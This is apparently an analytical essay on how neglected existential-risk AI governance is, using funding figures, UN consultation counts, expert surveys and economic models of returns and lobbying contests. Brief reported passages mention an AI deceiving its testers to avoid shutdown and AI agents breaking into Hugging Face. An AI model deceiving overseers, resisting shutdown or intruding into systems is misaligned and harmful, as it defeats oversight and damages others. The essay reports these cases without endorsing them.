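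Neglectedness can therefore differ for money and for workers. Between Hilton's early estimates and the 2025 ones, annual funding rose from about $50 million to $566 million, and the number of people rose from about 300 to 1,100. In percentage terms, an extra dollar now adds about one-eleventh as much as it did then, while an extra worker adds more than a quarter as much. The comparison is rough, since the 2025 counts are broader and AI companies themselves pay many of the workers. But it somewhat supports the common view that existential-risk work now lacks people more than money, at least outside advocacy and small projects.

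### Whether the donors have too much influence

Müller and Spielkamp claim that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources", which looks right for philanthropic funding. The existential-risk funders on Manifund's list gave $566 million in 2025, over five times Humanity AI's yearly rate of giving, although much of that money paid for technical research.

The money also comes from few people. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported that the organisation directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, of which just over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2026 Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Dagens PS summarises the general objection that a few very rich people gain disproportionate influence over society when they decide which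 of its problems matter most.

Critics say this money has given existential-risk donors too much influence in policy circles. Politico reported in 2023 that a network backed by Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared the fellows would draw attention away from present harms and towards licensing rules that suit large AI companies.

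A dozen fellows are very few compared with the 3,400 people who lobbied on AI that year, many of them for companies with no interest in extinction risk. But a fellow who drafts a senator's questions may matter more than a hundred lobbyists waiting for a meeting. Nobody has measured how much influence the fellows had.

Another reply concerns the donors' motives. In October 2026 Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures, by default, donate the equity from their investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in the policies they fund. KSL reports that Moskovitz and Tuna had already moved their own Anthropic stake into a non-profit. These steps weaken the charge that the donors stand to profit, but they don't address the charge that the donors set the agenda.

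Personal ties to AI companies remain too. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, reports that Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Some people who worry about extinction suspect that such ties have made donors too gentle with AI companies, and cite the lack of money for groups like the Center for AI Policy as an example. Others in the same discussion thought the funders were sincere and had more faith in the companies than the center did.

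## Counting attention and output

Headcounts and budgets do not show whether an official with "AI policy" in her job title spends the year on copyright or on AI systems that could escape human control. Several people have therefore studied the field's consultation responses, draft laws, speeches, official meetings and survey answers. These are easier to examine than how people spend their working days, but they measure effort less directly, because how much people talk about a danger may not match how much they work on it.

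### The UN submissions

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that tries to persuade policymakers to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he describes an exact-text search of the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that first met in Geneva in July 2026. "Cyber" appeared in 518 submissions, biorisk in 32, "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" in 15 each, and "takeover" in one. Segerie concludes that almost nobody talks about existential risk, even among organisations that care enough about AI governance to answer a UN consultation.

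A reader pointed out that a submission can discuss the danger without using those words. The reader had Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, check every submission for concern about loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or something similar, and it flagged 108 (7%). The African Union, for example, warned that an AI system might deceive its testers to avoid being shut down. South Korea's AI Safety Institute wrote that some advanced risks have tipping points, after which regulation may come too late. Neither passage, as the reader quoted it, contains any of the search terms.

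Segerie agreed that "takeover" was too narrow, but said that loss of control and existential risk are different. He used another model to review 64 submissions that his own tool had filed under "AI pursuing its own goals". About nine mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. That is 0.6% of the total, which is probably a little low because the reader's model had flagged at least 44 submissions outside his 64. If those used existential language at the same rate, they would add about six more and raise the share to 1%.

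| What counts as raising the subject | Submissions | Share of 1,534 | Increase from one more submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "takeover" | 1 | 0.07% | 100% |
| Existential terms, in Segerie's second check | about 9 | 0.6% | 11% |
| The word "superintelligence" | 15 | 1.0% | 7% |
| Loss of control or similar, in the reader's check | 108 | 7.0% | 0.9% |

The last column gives the formal measure of neglectedness, counting submissions instead of workers. Its values differ by a factor of about 100 between the first and last rows, though the rows are based on the same documents. The last row is the best guide to whether UN officials hear about loss of control at all, and the second row is the best guide to whether they hear about extinction. The first row is of little use for either.

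The comparison with "cyber" is also lopsided. An exact search for "cyber" would find "cybersecurity" and "cyberbullying", including passing mentions, while "takeover" is one of many ways to describe a single danger. Other terms are too broad because different groups use them to mean different things. Segerie found that more than 200 submissions called for "red lines", and he suggests that existential-risk groups could build a joint campaign on them. But the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) also asks for red lines in its submission to the Dialogue, meaning bans on AI practices that violate human rights. It wants governance grounded in "lived realities, rather than hypothetical future risks". A search for "red lines" would wrongly count the coalition as an ally of the existential-risk groups it disagrees with.

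Segerie blames the low count partly on self-censorship, including his own. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website during a redesign, which he now regards as a mistake. Self-censorship may explain the silence of groups like his, but most of the other organisations probably just work on something else. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to join the field, because people who already hold a view can start voicing it without new recruits, whereas persuading those who have never considered the danger takes more work. Segerie tells readers to discount his argument because his organisation does the kind of advocacy he recommends.

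### Laws, legislators and meetings

A larger project has sorted laws and other official documents by the risks they cover. It uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar texts kept by CSET, the Georgetown research centre that counted AI job vacancies. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the chosen model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* extends the classification to over 1,000 documents from a March 2026 copy of the archive, using a list of 24 types of risk.

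The five types covered by the most documents were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency. The five covered by the fewest were AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. The category on MIT's list closest to loss of control, AI systems that pursue goals of their own, is in neither group, so it must rank somewhere in the middle. By this measure, American lawmakers neglect some mainstream subjects, such as environmental harm, more than they neglect loss of control.

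The ranking is rough, however. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that most of the documents are proposals from the US federal government, and that the model tends to mark a risk as covered whenever a text uses the language of governance. The Initiative also disregards the high rank of "governance failure" because the model misapplied that category. Even a bill that covers a risk thoroughly may never become law.

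Companies' own rules seem to have similar gaps. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay that tabulates which frameworks cover which risks, finds that AI companies' frameworks are strong on technical safety but leave out market concentration and the displacement of workers. It attributes this to the companies' interest in growth, which safe products support and rules about market power would limit. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that newcomers can expect companies to help more with testing models than with competition policy.

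The available counts of legislators cover those who have spoken publicly about the issue. Segerie cites a tracker that shows 39 members of the US Congress, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, publicly discussing AGI or loss of control by mid-2026. That is about 7% of the 535 members, up from "a handful" in early 2023. He adds that the number doubles roughly every five and a half months, which can't be right for the whole period. If "a handful" means five, the number doubled about every 14 months over the roughly 41-month period. Even starting from one member, it would have doubled only about every eight months. The faster rate might describe a recent stretch.

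Talking about a danger also takes little commitment. Segerie counts only about three members who make some sacrifice to push for action. That count is a better guide than the 39 to how much legislative work is going on, though the 39 is useful for judging whether Congress has heard of the problem.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, including ten for Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one. Segerie cites these figures as evidence that existential-risk groups are badly outnumbered. They do show that industry gets far more access to officials, but they group meetings by type of visitor rather than by subject, so the 12 civil society meetings could include some with digital-rights groups as well as some with people worried about extinction.

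### What experts worry about

Surveys could measure neglectedness directly by asking experts which risks get less work than they deserve, but the largest recent ones measure concern instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and asked each to choose the three risks, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. The experts disagreed widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%, disinformation with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities, meaning skills in AI systems that could cause mass harm, with 21.6%.

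Power centralisation is the experts' second-biggest concern and one of the five risks covered by the fewest documents in the MIT map. That makes it a good candidate for a neglected subject, at least in American lawmaking. It also belongs to both fields, since it concerns competition lawyers as well as longtermists.

In 2020 Andrew Critch scored areas of technical AI research for neglectedness, educational value and helpfulness to existential safety. He gave fairness 6 out of 10 for helpfulness and accountability 8, because he thought work on them prepares people and institutions to hold developers to account. Research on how AI systems learn people's preferences got 1, since he reasoned that companies already had strong reasons to do it. The scores are out of date, but they show how an expert on existential risk could value some mainstream topics above work that sounds more relevant to that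 risk.

The choice of experts matters too. In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, which Segerie cites, the top priorities were advocacy, policy and governance. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that any gathering as large as the one surveyed includes a few leading thinkers and many people who aren't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about it.

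The survey most often cited against existential-risk work is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. It asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs.

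As with the UN submissions, the result depends on the categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were each counted separately from existential risk. Adding all four gives 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. That is an upper limit, because some answers may fall into more than one of the four, and people who worry about alignment don't necessarily worry about extinction. The fair figure is between 3.4% and 10.4%, so most researchers had a different main worry.

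Karanam goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and says the survey suggests that they aren't. But a question about researchers' greatest worry can't show that. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and is nearly certain there will be more misinformation might well name misinformation as the greatest worry.

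The 5% figure has its own problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. AI Impacts replies that four different wordings gave similar answers, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the other. This answers the charge that one badly worded question produced the result, but it doesn't account for sceptics who refused to answer any of the questions.

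Americans show the same gap between prompted and unprompted concern. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 43% said they were concerned about AI causing human extinction. When Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only about 1% mention AI. Prompted answers are a fair guide to whether people would accept a policy, but politicians seeking votes have more reason to watch the unprompted ones.

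### Attention in 2026

Most of these counts predate the events of late 2026. The MIT map stops in March, the UN submissions came in before the July meeting, and the count of legislators is from about the same time. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a commenter on Segerie's essay soon recommended raising the attack in calls to members of Congress. None of the counts can show whether the attack changed what legislators talk about.

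Evidence from earlier in the year suggests that officials gave more attention to AI security but not much more to loss of control. Segerie says that in ministerial meetings after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, officials became more interested in cyberattacks but not in other AI risks, and some asked whether it was all hype. At the G7 summit that year, child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda. The ministers' declaration also mentioned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not loss of control. After the Geneva meeting in July, CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* listed the recurring themes as closing global divides in AI, building capacity, protecting human rights and children, and international cooperation.

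Segerie's account of the meetings is one advocate's recollection, and a summary by two co-chairs will favour subjects on which 163 national delegations can agree. Still, if loss of control had become a leading subject in diplomacy by July, it would probably appear somewhere in the declaration or the summary.

Later counts will be harder to interpret, because companies that follow the European Union's code of practice will write about loss of control whether or not their staff are worried about it. A search of documents from 2027 could find many more mentions than one from 2025 even if nobody else had joined the field out of concern. Opinion polls don't have this problem. Americans on AI, a tracker that NORC at the University of Chicago helps run every two weeks, found in its first wave that 77% of Americans thought AI was already behaving in ways its developers didn't intend, or was likely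 to. Repeating that question should show how much public opinion shifts after an incident.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics would prefer that attention to existential risk stay low. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that the real threats are existing ones, such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. An article in Noema warned in 2023 that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a similar complaint by the editors of *Nature* that year.

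These critics think existential risk gets too much attention, and Segerie thinks it gets almost none. Both can be right, because a subject can fill newspaper headlines and still hardly appear in the files that officials read. AlgorithmWatch objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets in a debate where technology executives and famous scientists are prominent, while Segerie counted submissions to a UN consultation.

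The argument for crowding out is that people and institutions have limited attention and copy one another's priorities. A minister who spends an hour on extinction has an hour less for other issues. But she might otherwise have spent that hour on roads or pensions rather than other AI issues, and news about one danger from AI might make her more curious about the others.

Another version of the argument is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts hype and investment and so draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the investment then increased worry about extinction. But it acknowledges that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms.

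The evidence from 2023, when extinction first became a regular subject in the news, is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October, since revoked, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the dangers of advanced models. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. By contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

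Google search interest in most leading critics of AI's present harms stayed level or rose after the spring of 2023. In a regression on searches from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk is associated with a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other topics, the effect is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. These figures probably don't measure cause and effect, because something outside the model, such as a lawsuit or a new product, probably affected both kinds of search at once. Work on present harms could also have grown, but less than it would have without the interest in existential risk.

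Experiments avoid that difficulty. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

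Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If this concern crowded out concern about immediate harms among readers, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Instead, the rating of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third, where the rise could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance.

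These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. But they rated each risk on a separate scale, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, and they never had to divide a budget between the risks. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage.

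The critics were mostly worried about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the dangers of treating AI as if it were human, points out that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

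A better test would follow a body with a fixed amount of time, such as a parliamentary committee that can hold 20 hearings a year, and record what each new hearing on loss of control replaced. If the new hearings usually replaced ones on bias or jobs, they would have taken time from mainstream AI policy, and anyone who cares about both would have to subtract that loss from the benefit. If they replaced hearings on unrelated subjects, AI policy as a whole would have gained time. Even with that record, people who think extinction is very unlikely would object to losing a single hearing on bias, while those who think it could happen within a few years would accept losing several.

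## How the size of a field changes the value of one more worker

By the middle estimates, about 500 people work on the governance side of existential risk and about 3,000 on the rest of AI policy. One more person therefore increases the smaller group by six times as large a percentage. Whether that person also does six times as much good there depends on how results grow with the workforce, which varies between kinds of policy work.

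### Diminishing returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who gave the three ratios their exact definitions, also made the main argument that progress grows with the logarithm of resources. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, applies it to areas made up of many separate, one-off problems, such as a research field or lobbying for a range of related policy changes. If B is the benefit, R the number of workers and k a constant,

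B = k × log R, plus a constant

and the marginal value is k/R. Each doubling of the field brings the same benefit, and one more worker among 3,000 does a sixth as much good as one more among 500.

A companion essay, *Areas of endeavour*, gives the reasoning. Suppose an area has as many problems that take 10 to 100 days to solve as problems that take 100 to 1,000 days, and so on up the scale, and that the harder problems are no more valuable on average. If people start with the easiest problems, the 100-to-1,000-day problems take about ten times as much work as the 10-to-100-day ones and bring the same benefit.

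Some policy work looks like this. Getting one agency to publish its reports of AI accidents might take a few weeks, while writing a good testing standard might take a year. But Cotton-Barratt also assumes that no single success is worth far more than all the others, which many people in existential-risk work would dispute. If a binding treaty is both the hardest success to achieve and by far the most valuable, returns needn't fall as the field grows. He has another argument for a logarithmic curve that applies to a single problem of that kind, which is that when nobody knows even roughly how much work the problem needs, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of being enough.

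People don't always start with the easiest problems either. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, they work on 100 problems at once, each 5% harder than the last. On a logarithmic curve, doubling the total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 would halve the value of the next unit. In the spreadsheet, that value fell by a factor of only 1.4. He suspected this was an artefact, because people in the model run out of problems, while real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

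His evidence comes mostly from science and industry. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while the resources spent on developing them grew exponentially, as a logarithmic curve would predict. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in young ones. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure that counting first-rate contributors measured progress well, and none of this evidence comes from politics.

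The square root matters because existential-risk governance is a young field. The square root is one case of a power law, in which results are proportional to R^a and marginal value to R^(a−1). The table shows how much more good an extra worker does in the smaller of two fields than in the larger, assuming that equal numbers of people would get equal results in either.

| How results grow | Other field 6 times as large | 10 times as large | 60 times as large |
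|---|---|---|---|
| log R | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| R^0.5 (square root) | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| R^0.75 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| R (constant returns) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R^1.5 (increasing returns) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If a field's total output grows with the square root of its headcount, the sixfold difference in headcount makes one more worker 2.4 times as valuable in the smaller field. The difference between a good job and a mediocre one could easily outweigh that. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI policy, so anyone who quotes the full factor of six is relying on an analogy with drug development.

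Even where returns do diminish, a field's size may reflect what other people know about it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a forum essay, considers well-informed donors who all have the same values. They would move money between causes until the next dollar did equal good in each, so a newcomer could learn nothing about where to help from the size of each cause. Like 80,000 Hours, the essay therefore favours causes that are small because other people undervalue them. This makes size more useful for comparing existential-risk work with mainstream AI policy, since their funders want different things. Size is a less reliable guide within existential-risk work, where a few funders with similar values have already chosen how much to spend on advocacy and how much on research.

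### What happens in large sciences

Research on science gives some idea of how quickly returns can fall in a crowded field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In larger fields, the ranking of the most-cited papers changes less from year to year. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000.

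Chu and Evans also scored papers for disruption. A paper scores highly if later authors cite it without citing the older work it builds on. The last column below shows their percentages multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers in the field that year | Share of them in the top 5% for disruption | Number of such papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

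Fields with 100,000 papers have about seven times as many highly disruptive papers as fields with 1,000. If R is the number of papers in a field, the number of highly disruptive ones grows roughly as R^0.6 between 1,000 and 10,000 papers, and as about R^0.2 between 10,000 and 100,000. So large fields still produce more new ideas than small ones, but each additional paper in a large field is much less likely to contain one.

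Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, and new ideas that arrive quickly compete for attention, so none has time to spread. Chu and Evans accept that their data can't establish the cause. In their *Supplementary Information*, they could not rule out that a field first settles on a productive set of ideas and then grows because of them. But field size was still associated with the pattern after they allowed for the passage of time.

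A field of 500 people is at or below the small end of this range, so the study gives no reason to think existential-risk governance has too many researchers. Officials who read policy proposals can also be overloaded, but they hear from everyone who works on AI, so the size of the wider field can make it harder for a newcomer to existential-risk work to get their attention. An official may overlook a new proposal on loss of control because more than 1,500 other submissions arrived in the same consultation, even though few of them mention that danger.

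The best-known work on falling research productivity is by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. According to a figure quoted in the discussion under *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, it now takes 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors on a chip as it did in the early 1970s. The essay's author replied that a chip now has about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many per year as before. Returns per researcher have therefore fallen in terms of percentage growth but risen enormously in terms of the number of transistors added.

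With existential risk, the choice between percentages and amounts has the opposite effect. Halving a 10% risk removes five percentage points, and halving it again removes only 2.5. If each halving also takes more people than the one before, as it does with transistors, an extra person does less good for both reasons. But reducing risk through policy may not resemble chip design at all, since one well-timed law could do more than years of steady work.

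### Fields that are too small

When Šimčikas (2020, *A cause can be too neglected*) looked into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, he thought it was an advantage that apparently nobody was working on these problems. He later decided it was also a disadvantage. The first people to work on such a problem have no earlier research to build on and no mentors. They probably have to start an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, then raise money from people who have never heard of the issue. In contrast, someone who wants to fund suicide hotlines can give to an existing one, whose staff can also train others.

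A simple model of this has a minimum size, F, below which a field achieves nothing:

B = 0 if R is less than F
B = k × log₂(R/F) if R is F or more

Suppose F is 20 people. The figures below are in units of k, the benefit that a doubling brings once a field is running.

| People who join together | Benefit in a field of 10 | Benefit in a field of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.07 |
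| 30 | 1 | 0.38 |

One person or a team of five does more good in the field of 100, but a funder who can pay for 30 people should build up the field of 10. A reply to Šimčikas makes the same point about the formula for neglectedness, suggesting that people calculate the percentage increase from the full investment they are prepared to make, rather than from one person or one dollar. The first person to join the field of 10 could still do a lot of good if she brings in the other 29, or finds out early that the problem isn't worth their time. Šimčikas considered set-up costs only a minor argument against new causes, partly because that kind of information is valuable.

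Šimčikas accepted that the formula still holds if solvability is set low enough, but for new causes he found it easier to think directly about what he could do and what might result. When a reader thought that skills from other animal campaigns would transfer, he replied that he expected this for lobbying legislators but not for campaigns against companies, because those depend on customers who care about animals.

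Many policy skills transfer to work on AI. Someone who has written a safety standard for medical devices or taken a privacy bill through a parliament knows most of what they need to do the same for advanced AI, and can learn the technical side from colleagues. A large mainstream field therefore makes the smaller one easier to set up.

With about 500 people, existential-risk governance as a whole is surely past its minimum size, but parts of it may not be. A country with two specialists has nobody to train a third or take over if one leaves. Supervisors may be scarce even where trainees aren't. The 2026 hiring survey projected that AI safety research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in one year, about two for every person on McAleese's 2025 list. An experienced manager could then add far more than another junior researcher, though either would add one to a headcount.

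A business whose costs fall as it grows can undercut its competitors, so it has a reason to expand until the easy gains are gone. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* questions whether underfunded but promising charities face the same pressure. A charity that distributes mosquito nets could borrow to expand, advertise its lower cost per life saved and repay the loan from new donations, because many of its donors compare results. But a research institute would find it hard to show that it had become more efficient, and donors might not respond if it did. Advocacy groups have the same difficulty, so some may stay too small for years.

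Coalitions are another possible source of increasing returns. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues that support for a popular cause can attract more support, as when each new protester makes a demonstration more powerful. Legislation has a sharper threshold. A bill in the US House of Representatives needs 218 votes if every member votes, so an eleventh vote would achieve nothing if the bill were certain to get only ten others. But nobody knows the final count years in advance, so the value of persuading one more member early is the chance that her vote proves decisive, plus any influence she has on her colleagues. For a proposal with three committed supporters, her influence probably matters more.

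### Contests

Set-up costs and diminishing returns both leave out opponents. Where one side wants a law and the other wants to stop it, economists often use a model that works like a lottery. In *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010), Alan buys A tickets and Bob buys B, and each one's effort changes the other's chances. If x is one side's effort and y is the other's, the first side wins with probability

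p = x/(x + y)

and a small increase in x raises that probability at the rate

y/(x + y)².

In *The theory of contests*, Corchón traces this literature to Gordon Tullock's papers of 1967 and 1980 and Anne Krueger's 1974 paper. Tullock studied rent-seeking, in which people spend money on winning a privilege, such as a monopoly or a tariff, rather than on producing something.

| Opponents' effort | Gain from one more unit if own effort is 1 | If own effort is 10 |
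|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| 99 | 0.0099 | 0.0083 |

(These are rates for small additions. If both sides start at 1, a whole extra unit raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.67, a gain of 0.17.)

A side with one unit of effort gains about 25 times as much from the next unit against an equal opponent as against one with 99. An additional advocate can therefore be less useful when her side is heavily outspent, even if she has few colleagues. Against an opponent with 99 units, growth in her own side from 1 unit to 10 reduces the value of the next unit by only about a sixth, whereas logarithmic returns would imply a fall of nine-tenths. Someone who multiplies by neglectedness in such a contest without adjusting the solvability estimate will greatly overstate the advantage of joining a small group.

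In 2023, industry had 84 meetings on AI at the European Commission and civil society had 12. If they had all concerned a single yes-or-no decision, which they didn't, and each side's chance of winning had equaled its share of the meetings, one more civil-society meeting would have raised that side's chance by about 0.9 percentage points. If industry had also had only 12 meetings, the gain would have been 2 points.

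Tullock's model can also raise x and y to a power before comparing them. If both are squared and the stronger side has 9 units, the weaker side's chance of winning rises at a rate of 0.024 per extra unit when it has 1 unit, and 0.045 when it has 2. The weaker side then has increasing returns, and would do better to put all its effort into one bill than to spread it over ten.

*Inside the West Wing* (Langtry 2022) models a government that faces many such contests with limited political capital, meaning anything that helps it win legislators' votes. If the government can't make deals, it spreads its capital over every contest in proportion to importance. If it can make deals, it concedes some laws to interest groups in return for help, then uses that help to win the remaining contests outright. Langtry's example is Barack Obama's health-care reform. Leaked emails show that the drug industry's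 association was willing to spend $150 million on advertisements for the reform, while the administration dropped a plan to let people re-import cheaper medicines.

In this model, unless the government concedes everything, it gives way where the interest groups' demands do the least harm. Once it has conceded a law, lobbying by anyone else makes no difference. Someone who wants strict rules for advanced AI might therefore achieve most before the bargaining starts, by convincing ministers that giving way on those rules would be harmful. This is only an inference from theory. Langtry supports the mechanism with one well-documented case but doesn't test it on data.

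Evidence on whether real lobbying follows the lottery formula is mixed. If two equal sides each value winning at V, the formula implies that each will spend V/4, because each dollar beyond that would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. A law that would cost AI companies $1 billion, and would be worth as much to its supporters, should therefore attract $250 million from each side. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on all its federal lobbying in 2024. Dickson et al. call this kind of gap between spending and the prize the Tullock paradox, but note that people in experiments often spend too much. They explain both results with diminishing marginal utility, which makes people spend more relative to the size of the prize when the prize is small. *Efficient Rent-Seeking* found that total spending could in theory be much less or much more than the prize, depending on how the contest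 works, and leaves the problem unsolved.

Studies of results don't settle the matter either. In the comments on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, one reader cited research on lobbying and campaign finance as evidence of diminishing returns. The author objected that the lobbying article actually found that lobbying works better on issues the public pays little attention to. That finding compares different issues, so it doesn't show that the second dollar spent on an issue does less than the first. Some studies found that campaign spending had an effect in primaries and local elections, while others found no effect in general elections. Under the lottery formula, the $15 million spent for Alex Bores and the $8.3 million spent against him would have given him a 64% chance of winning. He lost, but a single race isn't enough to tell whether that estimate was wrong.

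The formula is probably right about the direction of the effect but unreliable about its size. It applies to licensing bills, primaries and other fights in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A course that teaches regulators how to test AI models has few opponents, so diminishing returns describe it better. If the finding about public attention holds for AI, advocates may also do unusually well on obscure technical rules, such as what a company must write in an accident report. The public and the press neglect those rules, but that kind of neglect has little to do with how many people work in AI policy.

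### When the work is needed

Headcounts describe a single year, but work on a problem adds up until the solution is needed. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses this to compare work aimed at an early arrival of advanced AI with work aimed at a late one. If returns are logarithmic, the value of a little extra work for either case is proportional to

p × n / r

where p is the probability of that case, n is how useful today's work would be in it, and r is all the work that people will have done on the problem by then.

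A field of 1,100 people that grows by 25% a year would supply about 4,200 person-years of work over the next three years and about 120,000 over the next 15. If p and n were the same in both cases, an extra person-year would do about 29 times as much good in the three-year case. If the field has always grown at this rate, it has already done about 4,400 person-years of work, and including them lowers the ratio to about 15. Someone who thinks the three-year case is at least a fifteenth as likely as the 15-year case should then focus on the three-year case, unless today's work is much less useful there.

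The growth rate greatly affects the total over 15 years but barely changes it over three. At 18% a year, the low figure for recent growth in non-technical work, the 15-year total falls to about 67,000. At 71%, the high figure, it would be almost 5 million, which is unrealistic because no field can keep up such a rate.

In 2015, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the terms in the formula, using "soon" to mean within 20 years and "later" to mean the 50 years after that. Their median guesses were that the soon case was 0.22 times as likely as the later case, that work on it would be 1.5 times as well directed, and that the later case would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying the three made extra work on the soon case about 3.3 times as valuable. The guesses came from five to eight people, varied widely, and are now of historical interest, but they show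 how extra work on a less likely outcome could still be more valuable.

Cotton-Barratt's second model reverses the result. It assumes that extra work today attracts more people later, so a 1% increase now keeps the total 1% higher permanently. Each percentage increase is worth the same on a logarithmic curve, so the value of extra work depends on how much work each case has received so far, and no longer on the date. With the same researchers' guesses, work on the later case came out about one and a half times as valuable. He built the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

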